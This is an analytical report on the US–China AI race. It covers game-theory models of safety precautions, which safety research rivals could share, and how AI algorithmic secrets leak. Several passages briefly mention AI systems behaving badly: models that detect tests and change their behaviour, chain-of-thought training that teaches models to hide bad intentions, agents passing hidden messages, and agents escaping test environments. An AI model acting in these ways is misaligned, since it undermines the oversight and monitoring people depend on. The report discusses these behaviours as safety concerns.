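The leader wants as much safety as it can afford without provoking the second team. It therefore chooses

safety level = lead ÷ enmity, with a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster. The second team would then get 0.05 whether it overtook or stayed behind, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.3, and would prefer that to the 0.1 it gets by staying behind. Halving enmity to 0.4, or doubling the lead to 0.4, would let the leader choose 0.5 without being overtaken. With enmity still at 0.8, a lead of 0.8 or more would let it take every precaution.

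Using Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, the overall chance of disaster with two teams comes out as follows:

| Enmity | Maximum capability (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

A higher μ makes the race safer because differences in skill then matter more than anything a team can gain by skipping precautions. Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row because a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind can't tell when taking a risk would be worthwhile.

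The comparison between the last two columns is less clear-cut. When teams know only their own capability, the winner takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. When teams also know each other's capability, the winner takes large risks whenever the two are close in capability, even if both are very strong. As μ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are close. At full enmity and a μ of 4, the chance of disaster is about 8% with private knowledge and 23% with public knowledge. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, as in the third row, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge.

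Washington and Beijing know a good deal about their own developers, and anyone can test the other side's public models, so neither government can choose the ignorance in the first of these three columns. They can only choose somewhere between the other two conditions, where the advantage of secrecy is smaller and sometimes disappears.

Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. They treat enmity as something people can reduce, for instance by sharing technologies or agreeing on common aims. With a μ of 1, moving from private knowledge at full enmity to public knowledge at half enmity would cut the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%. If disclosure made two governments that much less hostile, it would be worth the danger of revealing a close race. If they stayed as hostile as before, disclosure would not lower the risk with a μ of 1, and would raise it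 with a μ of 2.

### What difference luck makes

In that model the team with the highest score always wins, however small its advantage. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this assumption is too strong, because research involves luck and a weaker team sometimes makes the discovery first. They keep most of the set-up, but use two states instead of several teams and let the lower-scoring state win some of the time.

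How often that happens depends on the decisiveness of the race, *m*. If the scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state's chance of winning is

exp(*m* × *k*₁) / [exp(*m* × *k*₁) + exp(*m* × *k*₂)]

When *m* is zero, each state is equally likely to win the race. With a score advantage of 0.2, a state wins about 55% of the time if *m* is 1, about 88% if *m* is 10, and almost always if *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the result approaches the rule that Armstrong and colleagues used.

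Emery-Xu and colleagues find that revealing capabilities has two opposite effects. Some states discover they are far apart and compete less. Others discover they are close and cut precautions sharply to get ahead. In a highly decisive race, the second effect is stronger because a tiny advantage is enough to win, so public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge. In a less decisive race, giving up some safety improves a state's chances only slightly, so fewer states do it. The first effect is then stronger, and public knowledge makes the race safer.

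Their reply therefore limits the earlier result to races where small leads settle the outcome. It is hard to say whether frontier AI is one of them. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low when researchers must search through many ideas to find one that works. Developers have made much of their recent progress by scaling up familiar methods, which suggests that the race to the next model is fairly decisive, though a race to a new kind of system would be less so. Both models of the race also assume a single winner, whereas a Chinese laboratory that reaches a given capability seven months late can still use it.

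Both models also leave out mistaken beliefs. Even when the teams don't know each other's capabilities, they know which levels are possible and how likely each one is. Real governments can be badly wrong about their rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the American atomic bomb project, which favoured speed over safety partly because the US government didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. Accurate information about German progress might have slowed that race, because Germany had already fallen far behind.

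### Knowing that the other side has stopped

An agreement to slow down also requires knowing what the rival is doing now. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that improve a technology until each decides to stop for good. They think the model may also apply to countries such as the United States and China. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. As long as either firm keeps going, both risk a disaster that would wipe out all their future profits. Once both have stopped, the risk ends, and they can go on earning from what they have built.

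If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither will go past a certain point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too, because the rival would gain too little from going on alone to justify the danger.

A delay in detection weakens this. The firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices, and the danger continues all the while. If the delay is too long, both firms may race forever, because neither can gain by stopping alone. In a version of the model with constant risk, the firms need a detection rate of at least

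*r* × *α* / (*λ* − *α* + *β*)

to rule this out. Here *r* is how heavily they discount the future, *α* is how fast a firm's profits grow with its own technology, *β* is how fast they shrink with its rival's, and *λ* is the rate of disaster. The required rate falls as the danger rises, since a firm that expects a disaster has less to lose by stopping. With Fudenberg and Koh's example values (0.1, 0.5, 0.25 and 1), the result is one fifteenth per unit of time, or an average delay of 15 units.

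So far each firm knows that the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that the rival might be a "crazy" type that never stops. If each firm thinks its rival is very likely to be crazy, both race until disaster. At medium levels of trust that the rival is rational, both may stop at once or both may race forever, depending on what each expects. At high levels of trust, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. If the odds that a rival is rational are twice the threshold for high trust, the chance that they race forever is at most one in four.

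Faster detection can make rivals less willing to stop first, unless it is very fast. Suppose two rivals have agreed to stop on the same day, and one considers carrying on until it has proof that the other has stopped. If proof takes a long time, waiting means a long period of danger, so it may be better to stop on the agreed day and hope the other does too. Waiting is less dangerous when proof comes quickly, but both rivals can reason this way, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping first becomes attractive again only when detection is very fast, because a rational rival would see it and follow almost at once.

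In Fudenberg and Koh's example, disaster would arrive after one unit of time on average if the race continued, and a firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If the average detection delay is longer than about 2.3 units, both firms may still stop together. They never stop if it is between 2.3 and 0.56 units, and stopping first becomes worthwhile if it is below 0.56. These values are illustrative, and the 8% is not an estimate of how much trust Washington and Beijing need. The direction of the effect matters more than the values, because a modest improvement in monitoring could destroy an understanding that a large improvement would secure.

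Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, draws a simpler lesson from the paper. He concludes that any slowdown will need ways for companies to share information about their AI development and tools to verify it, and he compares this with nuclear arms control. He quotes the finding that transparency can backfire but still reaches this conclusion. The paper supports fast checks more than slow or partial ones, and it doesn't suggest that verification can replace trust. Two rational firms that observe each other perfectly may still race to disaster if each is sufficiently convinced that the other will never stop.

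In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published two months later, Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms can slow down, pause and speed up again. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger begins when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that research. Firms can hide new AI systems for a while before deploying them, so a firm that secretly speeds up during that time builds a lead before its rival can respond.

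Suppose safety research advances at half the top speed of AI development, and companies keep their best models in-house for two months, as ChinaTalk estimates American companies do. A company that broke an agreement to develop AI no faster than safety research advances could gain a lead worth a month of work at top speed before its rival noticed. Whether that lead is tempting depends on the risk. Firms race if the risk is low enough, even when nothing is hidden, and can hold back if it is high enough, however long models stay hidden. At risk levels in between, the agreement can survive only if models stay hidden for no longer than a certain time.

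With one set of Fudenberg and Koh's parameter values and a constant risk, their formula puts that limit at about 5% of the average time to disaster when the risk is slightly above the minimum for cooperation, and about 55% when the risk is close to the level at which hidden models no longer matter. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting an embedded evaluator such as METR follow their internal progress. Rival governments would need an evaluator that both believed.

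### Which assumptions drive the difference

The four models disagree about openness largely because the parties in them learn different things and can do different things with what they learn.

| Model | What the parties learn | What they decide | Effect of knowing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | How capable each side is at the start | How many precautions to take, once | Often raises the risk, especially when enmity is high |
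| Emery-Xu and colleagues | The same | The same, but luck can decide the race | Making capabilities public lowers the risk unless small leads are decisive |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Whether the rival has stopped | When to stop for good | Helps if news travels very fast, but can do harm at medium levels of trust |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | How far the rival's hidden work has got | How fast to go at each moment | Makes restraint easier at medium levels of risk |

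The most important difference between the two models is whether rivals can respond to each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once, so knowing a rival's capability only helps them decide how much risk to take. In Fudenberg and Koh's, firms can watch each other and react, so a firm that expects its rival to notice what it does has a reason to show restraint. Governments with a lasting agreement are in a similar position to these firms, so evidence of what the other side is doing now should usually be worth more to them than secrecy, provided that it arrives quickly. A one-off exchange of capability estimates between hostile governments with no agreement in force is closer to Armstrong and colleagues' model, and could do harm if it showed that they were nearly level.

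None of these four models includes the kind of disclosure that worries governments most, where the information itself makes the rival stronger. *Racing to the Precipice* hints at what would happen. If enmity is 0.8 and a leaked method cuts the leader's advantage from 0.4 to 0.2, the leader's safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.25. On this view, guarding a lead also protects a country's ability to be careful, which is roughly IFP's case for extending the American lead.

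But a larger lead may not always be safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. According to the summary of Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile country that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. A very hostile one might use it while still behind. If relations were bad enough, the United States could therefore make China's choices more dangerous by staying far ahead.

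Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a bargain in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology, and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Each side has a reason to keep the bargain without an outside enforcer. But when being first brings large rewards, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the two countries is neither too wide nor too narrow. The leader would also have to find discoveries that are valuable enough to persuade the other country to accept the deal but would do little to help it build the technology it has agreed not to pursue.

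## Which safety knowledge can be shared without strengthening the rival?

Safety research seems like a good source of the valuable but harmless discoveries that Stafford and Trager's bargain requires. If an American laboratory learns how to stop AI agents from breaking out of a test environment, Americans are safer when Chinese laboratories know how too. But making a system easier to control often makes it more useful as well.

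*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) uses the term "capabilities externalities" for increases in general capability from safety research. One of its examples is truthfulness, since a model that makes fewer false statements is safer but also better at most of the jobs people want it for. The paper recommends that researchers report both effects and choose work that improves safety much more than capability. That advice helps researchers choose projects, but a government also has to consider who would get the extra capability.

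### How safety research adds capability

The best-known example of a safety technique that also makes models more capable is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. The reward model then scores the first model's answers during training. This lets developers train for goals that nobody can define exactly, such as being helpful without being harmful. It also teaches the model to do what users ask, which makes it a better product. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) mentions human feedback as a safety technique that also improves performance. As early as 2022, *The Expertise Problem*, a paper on learning from specialists' feedback, said that better reward models might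 lead to further gains in capability and so bring the dangers of advanced AI closer.

The basic method is now public, so neither country could gain much by hiding it. The remaining secrets are details such as the tasks and the scoring code, which an auditor would also need to see. Developers use post-training both to improve a model's behavior and to make it more capable, so a recipe for one reveals a good deal about how to do the other.

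Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, for instance which of its components represent a particular concept. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, interpretability could improve monitoring and evaluation. It might also suggest better architectures. If researchers found that a few components perform most of the computation in long calculations while many others contribute almost nothing, a developer could enlarge the useful components in the next model, remove the others and get the same performance with less compute. This effect is more speculative than that of human feedback. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) raises a different concern, that people could use the same tools to make models better at deception or to remove their safety mechanisms.

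Sharing evaluation methods can make a rival's models more capable, because testers have to find out the most a model can do, which they call elicitation. Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of hacking tasks when testers just ask it to, and 60% after they find the right instructions and tools. The testers need the higher figure to judge the danger, but anyone who learns how they got it can get more out of their own models. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling language models to "think step by step", which greatly improved their results on many tasks. Some developers later built the phrase into the standing instructions of their reasoning models. A government would lose nothing by sharing that trick today, but it might want to protect whatever its testers have discovered since.

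### Four risks and four areas of research

Bucknall and colleagues look at what could go wrong if rival states did safety research together. None of the 22 authors works at a Chinese institution, but the four risks they describe could worry either government:

- The research might advance the most capable AI systems in the world, including dangerous ones.
- It might help the rival more than it helps the country sharing its knowledge.
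- It might reveal other national secrets. A joint study of how AI could attack a country's networks, for example, may require detailed knowledge of those networks.
- It might give the rival an opportunity to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software the two sides write together.

They then rate four areas in which governments already cooperate or experts have called for cooperation:

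| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Reveals other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

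Protocols are written procedures and good practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a threshold at which a developer must add safeguards. The people drafting them mostly use knowledge that both sides already have, so neither learns much that would help it build anything. Even a standard for protecting model weights can set general requirements while each company keeps its defences secret. Bucknall and colleagues worry more that states and companies will use technical standards to advance their own interests, as they have before. An agreed threshold would ensure that Washington and Beijing mean the same thing by a dangerous result, but it wouldn't help either of them make a model safer.

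Research on verification is fairly safe to share because a verification tool confirms a claim about a system, such as how much compute a training run used, without improving the system. The two sides can also agree in advance on what the tool may reveal. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly over each other's territory with approved sensors of limited resolution. If the two governments develop the tool together, each is also more likely to trust it. But their engineers might need to know a lot about the other side's chips, and one side might insert a backdoor that lets it fake compliance. The suggested remedy is to develop the tools openly and pay outsiders to find flaws.

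These ratings apply to joint research on the tools, but using a tool on a real system could reveal more. In the earlier example, the Chinese auditors asked for a training method that the American company had only just invented, so the two governments couldn't have agreed in advance to reveal it.

Infrastructure is riskier to share because much of it has several uses. Two governments could build a computing cluster together for safety research, and one could then use it to train a dangerous model, although the other would have a better chance of noticing. Testing software is easier to share. An international network of AI safety institutes has already run a joint exercise using software from Britain and Singapore, and Bucknall and colleagues think such software probably doesn't require anyone to reveal sensitive infrastructure.

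Evaluations are among the harder areas to share, partly because they can reveal elicitation methods, which draw out a model's full capabilities. Tests for biological or nuclear dangers also contain specialist knowledge that governments want to keep secret, and developers can use a difficult test as a target for improving their models. A joint exercise might require one side to let the other use its model. But rivals could work together on less sensitive questions, such as whether a model makes false or biased statements, how well it behaves in different languages, or how reliable the tests are.

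Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas for cooperation, but say governments needn't avoid the other two. No risk in the table is rated above moderate. They leave the benefits for later research, so a low risk rating doesn't show that an area is worth the effort. They also don't rate interpretability or alignment research (trying to make models pursue the aims their developers intended), two of the areas where it is hardest to separate safety from capability.

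### What researchers from both countries support

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists research problems and identifies some "areas of mutual interest", where developers would benefit from sharing their work widely, even with competitors. It compares this with aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but cooperate on safety information and standards. The list came out of a meeting in Singapore in April 2025 of more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries. They included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who took part as individuals.

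The contributors' examples of safety knowledge that rivals could share include thresholds for unacceptable risk, records of serious incidents, and lessons about how well companies manage risk. A country might also want to warn others that a new system could help criminals around the world. The contributors make an exception for methods of eliciting more dangerous capabilities, which they say could be sensitive. They base the idea of mutual interest on Bucknall and colleagues' work but are a little more optimistic about evaluations, which they list with verification and standards as promising areas.

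After a second meeting in May 2026, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and more than 100 contributors published a new edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). This time the contributors included staff from Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance. The new edition adds several areas of mutual interest:

- filters that remove weapons instructions and child abuse material from training data
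- ways of managing the risks of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download
- hardware that could prove compliance without exposing company secrets
- common standards for identifying AI agents and for how they communicate

The contributors now define mutual interest more cautiously, as work on which developers can collaborate with minimal risk, and make a general exception for sensitive intellectual property. But they no longer include the specific warning about elicitation. They describe better testing for dangerous capabilities as a shared global interest and say it may become critical within months.

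Testers need stronger methods than they did in 2025 because some models now detect tests and change their behaviour. But a better elicitation technique can also help a rival improve its own models. The contributors recommend that every evaluation report describe the elicitation procedure, the part Bucknall and colleagues single out as particularly sensitive. Governments could reconcile the two positions by exchanging full reports on harmless skills and omitting the procedure from reports on dangerous ones, but then neither side could easily judge whether the other had tested its most worrying models properly.

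The 2026 Singapore Consensus is more doubtful about some other kinds of safety research, including scalable oversight, in which less capable systems supervise more capable ones. For instance, a weaker system might judge a debate between two strong ones. The contributors warn that this research isn't uniquely useful for safety, because developers could use it to build systems that humans can't reliably monitor. They also think it is unclear how much practical value interpretability adds to simpler methods. If it adds little, sharing it would neither help a rival much nor do much for safety.

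### Six things a government might share

The same reasoning applies to particular items a government might hand over:

| Item | Safety gain | Capability given away |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notice | Other developers can look for the same failure in their own systems | Very little: a rough idea of what the system can do |
| Evaluation protocol | Each side can interpret the other's test results | Little, unless it includes the elicitation procedure |
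| Hazardous test questions | Both sides can test for the same dangerous skills | Little about building AI, but possibly knowledge of weapons or hacking |
| Alignment training recipe | The rival's systems are less likely to pursue unintended aims | A lot: more dependable systems and details of post-training |
| Monitoring method | The rival can catch more misbehaviour by its systems | A moderate amount: the rival can run more agents with fewer people watching them |
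| Architecture | Auditors can tell whether a model could reason in a form people can't read | The most: cheaper training for every later model |

An incident notice best balances the safety benefit against the risk of strengthening the rival, if it describes the failure and leaves out the details of any attack. Suppose a Chinese laboratory reports that its agents sent each other hidden messages during a test. American developers could check their own systems for the same behavior without learning how the Chinese agents work. The two sides would have to agree on what counts as an incident, how serious it must be to report and who should hear about it. Otherwise, each might report its rival's embarrassing incidents but not its own.

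An evaluation protocol can specify how to record a model's version, the tools it had and what counted as success. Without this information, a score means little. If an American agent solves 40% of a set of tasks with internet access and a Chinese agent solves 30% without it, the scores don't show which is more capable.

Sharing hazardous test questions is harder to justify. A set of questions about making a pathogen more infectious may teach a reader which steps matter, even without the answers. A developer who has the questions can also train a model to fail them so that it appears safe. The two governments could instead agree on which subjects to cover and each write their own questions. Their results would be somewhat less comparable, but neither would have to share the dangerous material.

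A monitoring method is easier to share in outline than in detail. A rival could benefit from knowing that a second AI system should read an agent's actions and alert a person when something looks wrong. It doesn't need an American laboratory's exact rules, which would show an attacker how to avoid an alarm. But a description may not be enough to build a working monitor. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) discusses a study by Ding of how the United States shared nuclear safety technology with Russia and China. He found that the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Engineers helping a rival install a complicated monitoring system would face a similar problem because they would need to know how the rival's agents work.

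A rival's auditors who ask for a model's architecture only to rule out neuralese could still learn from it how to train a model with less compute. Architecture is therefore a poor thing to share voluntarily, though an agreement may sometimes require it.

### Should developers publish what they learn about alignment?

The alignment recipe is the most difficult item because sharing it could greatly improve safety but also greatly strengthen the rival. Many people would say that developers should publish such findings freely, since a badly aligned Chinese system could harm Americans and vice versa. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues similarly that companies can reduce risk more by coordinating than by working separately, and that working together can make rivals less hostile. Researchers already share a good deal. Bucknall and colleagues report that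 since 2017 Americans working on AI safety have written more papers with co-authors in China than in any other foreign country, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author.

The objection is that alignment also makes a rival's systems more usable. An army won't give an important job to an AI agent that ignores orders, and a company won't give one access to its accounts. The 2026 Singapore Consensus says that sharing safety research often gives up little or no competitive advantage, but it also supports the objection by listing doubts about reliability and security among the main obstacles to the adoption of AI agents. If those doubts are holding back adoption, a country that solves its rival's reliability problem gives it a significant economic advantage, and perhaps a military one. A covert project would benefit too, because its managers could trust AI systems to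 do more of the research without supervision.

Whether publication is worthwhile therefore depends partly on how hostile the countries are. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a rival's safe AI is worth 1 − *e* to the leader, where *e* is enmity. Suppose the leader's AI has an 80% chance of being safe. The rival has a 30% chance of winning the race, and its AI has only a 50% chance of being safe. If the leader publishes a good alignment method, the rival's chance of building a safe system rises to 70%, but its chance of winning also rises, to 35%. The leader's expected results are:

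without publication: 0.70 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.5 × (1 − *e*) = 0.56 + 0.15 × (1 − *e*)

with publication: 0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.7 × (1 − *e*) = 0.52 + 0.245 × (1 − *e*)

The leader does better by publishing if the level of enmity, *e*, is below about 0.58. Publication reduces the overall chance of disaster from 29% to 23.5% however hostile the countries are, but a sufficiently hostile leader would still keep the method secret because it cares too much about who wins. If publication instead raised the rival's chance of winning to 40%, the threshold would fall to about 0.38. If it didn't help the rival win at all, the leader would gain from publishing at any *e* below 1.

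These numbers are invented, but they show why a single rule for all alignment findings would be too broad. Some findings improve safety without making a rival's models much more capable. One such finding is that training a model's chain of thought can teach the model to hide bad intentions. A Chinese developer who knows this can avoid ruining its own monitoring.

Filters for training data are another good candidate for sharing. According to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, one experiment found that removing text about biological hazards before pre-training made a model over ten times more resistant to learning the subject later than post-training methods did. Since most Chinese developers release their models' weights, Americans would be safer if those models knew less about pathogens. The filter removes a dangerous capability from the rival's model, although someone could also use it to collect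 the dangerous text.

The case for publishing a complete alignment recipe is weaker, unless relations are good or the rival is close to building something very dangerous without it. The leader also can't be sure that the rival will use the recipe for safety. The 2026 Singapore Consensus says that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods. A careless laboratory might adopt the parts of a published recipe that make its agents more useful and skip the expensive checks. The leader could instead offer the recipe as part of an agreement and ask for evidence of those checks in return, but the rival would then have to reveal more about its own training.

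## How do AI research secrets leak, and can they be protected?

A developer can trade a training recipe for evidence of safety checks only if its rival doesn't already have the recipe. AI research secrets tend not to last, and many leak without anyone stealing them.

### How methods get out

AI research spreads most openly through publication. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, the same year as the best-known early paper on training models with human feedback. Chinese developers publish too, and any American laboratory can read DeepSeek's technical reports on how it trained its models.

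A finished product can also give an idea away. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the American research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), mentions reasoning models as an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. Once customers could see a model work through a problem before answering, other developers knew the approach was worth its compute.

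Researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs or return to their home country. Some may not realise that what they know is a trade secret. A contract can forbid a former employee from copying files or describing a method, but it can't make her repeat an experiment she remembers failing, and skipping such experiments can save her new employer months.

Methods are also recorded in code, documents and chat messages on many people's computers. An AI coding assistant that can read a company's whole codebase may show one team's method to another team that isn't allowed to see it.

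Secrets can also leak through inspectors' reports, because an inspector usually has to say something about how a training method works to explain why it is safe. Even if regulators announce only that a model passed and that it took a third of the usual compute to train, every other developer learns that a more efficient method exists.

A rival can also copy a model's behaviour by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Or it can spy on a company by hacking it, bribing an employee or planting one.

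### Why an idea is harder to guard than a file

Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte and the data center's outside connection carries one megabit per second. Copying the weights would take about three months, which gives the company plenty of time to notice. A 100-word description of the training method would take about five milliseconds over the same connection, and an employee could say it aloud in under a minute.

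A company can also keep weights in one place. An earlier RAND study recommended storing them only on servers, never on laptops, even for companies aiming for a fairly low level of security. A company can't confine ideas this way, because researchers have to discuss them, write them down and try them out.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four properties that affect how hard an insight is to protect: how complex it is, how many people need it for their work, where it is recorded, and whether outsiders can detect it. They find no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect. For example, the transformer's central mechanism was among the most valuable ideas in the field, but it was simple enough to leak in a conversation at a party.

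### Knowledge that travels and knowledge that doesn't

The AI Futures Project distinguishes between algorithmic progress that spreads easily, such as new architectures and optimisers, and progress that doesn't. An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. Many developers have used one called Adam together with weight decay, which shrinks each weight slightly at every step. Programmers used to add the shrinkage to the error signal, and Adam then rescaled it along with everything else, so some weights shrank less than they should have. A later version, AdamW, applies the shrinkage separately:

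new weight = old weight − Adam's adjustment − (decay rate × old weight)

A researcher could explain this change to a new employer in a sentence, and it would work on many kinds of model and on any chip.

Large libraries of training environments are much harder to pass on. An environment is a simulated task with a program that scores the model's attempts, such as a set of company accounts with errors to find. A former employee could tell a competitor that accounting tasks with hidden errors work well, but the competitor would still have to build thousands of them and remove the loopholes. A thief could copy the whole library, but it is large, so the defences that protect model weights would also help here.

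Methods designed for particular hardware are hard to reuse on other hardware. Software tuned to Google's own chips would be of little direct use on Huawei's. Methods tuned to Nvidia's chips are less protected in this way because, by Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia.

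Some methods work only above a certain scale. If a technique improves training runs on 100,000 chips but not on 10,000, a developer with only 10,000 chips gains nothing from knowing it.

The AI Futures Project would like regulation to steer companies toward the kinds of progress that spread slowly. But these may come to spread faster as AI agents get better at writing software. A competitor might one day use agents to rebuild a library of environments from a short description.

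### How fast methods spread now

From 2012 to 2023, the compute that language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, according to research that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. At that rate, a developer who learned no new methods for two years would need about eight times as much compute as one who had kept up.

Chinese developers have mostly kept up with American ones, and their models trailed by seven months on average in Epoch AI's data. Most of these developers publish their weights, so seven months is also roughly how long it takes before anyone can download a model that matches an earlier American one. But the lag measures capability and doesn't show how far methods have spread, since a Chinese laboratory may have caught up through its own research, published papers, more chips, theft or distillation.

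DeepSeek shows how hard it is to separate these causes. Its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several benchmarks, reportedly with about a tenth of the compute and budget. Better algorithms were at least part of the reason. But the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for training V3 covered only the final run, not earlier research. Analysts estimate that the company has spent well over $500 million on hardware. American security agencies also call the $5.6 million figure misleading, saying it leaves out the true cost of data that DeepSeek took from American models.

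### The dispute over distillation

Through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, a developer can gain some of the stronger model's capability without learning how it was produced. A company can't prevent this by securing its laboratory, because it sells those answers to customers.

OpenAI told American lawmakers in February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to replicate its models through distillation, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories of "industrial-scale campaigns". In April Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, made the same accusation in a memo (Eadicicco, 2026, *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in 'industrial-scale' campaign*). The Chinese embassy replied that China's development resulted from its own effort and international cooperation. By then American companies had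 started telling each other about distillation attempts, according to Semafor's *US accuses China of AI theft*.

The most detailed accusation came in September from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It alleges that these companies extracted billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of how they develop AI.

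Some of the details are inconsistent. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 came out that August, so DeepSeek could not have used GPT-5's answers to train R1, though it could have used them for later versions of V3. The claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development also goes further than IFP's estimate, in which distillation cuts the American lead from about 13 months to seven. That is a large effect, but Chinese developers' own work would still account for much of their progress.

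Two Chinese ministries responded the next day. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance" and called for more cooperation (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless but also defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. It accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported the Commerce Ministry's statement in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026).

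The ministry has a point about American companies. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. The law is also less clear than the accusations suggest. The American agencies say the Chinese companies broke terms of use, and Anthropic wants Congress to clarify that distillation attacks are illegal. Anthropic, which would benefit from both measures, thinks that stopping these attacks and closing the loopholes in chip controls could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months.

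### A stolen-secrets case and its outcome

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he uploaded confidential files to a personal account while pursuing business opportunities in China, where he later founded an AI company. At his trial, prosecutors presented more than 2,000 pages about Google's chips, networking equipment and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. In January 2026, a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) quotes an FBI official who called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

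In August, less than seven months after the verdict, the judge threw out the espionage convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. Economic espionage requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, the judge found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended this between May 2022 and April 2023. Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme and offered to help build the country's computing infrastructure, but only in late 2023, after he had finished uploading the files.

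The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months. He also ordered Ding to pay more than $189,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. In October, while Ding was appealing his conviction, the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The sanctions covered five Chinese entities, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026).

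Most of what Ding took was specific to Google's hardware, so it was hard to use elsewhere, and he needed thousands of pages to take it. A researcher who remembered a better optimiser would leave far less evidence. A prison sentence might deter other engineers, but prosecution can't make stolen information secret again, and it is slow compared with AI research. Prosecutors first indicted Ding 22 months after he began uploading files, and by then a method he took in the first week could have been obsolete.

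### RAND's five levels of protection

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of security for algorithmic insights, each designed to withstand a stronger attacker:

| Level | Attacker | Typical protections | Cost to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Secure logins, encrypted messages, monitored computers | Minimal |
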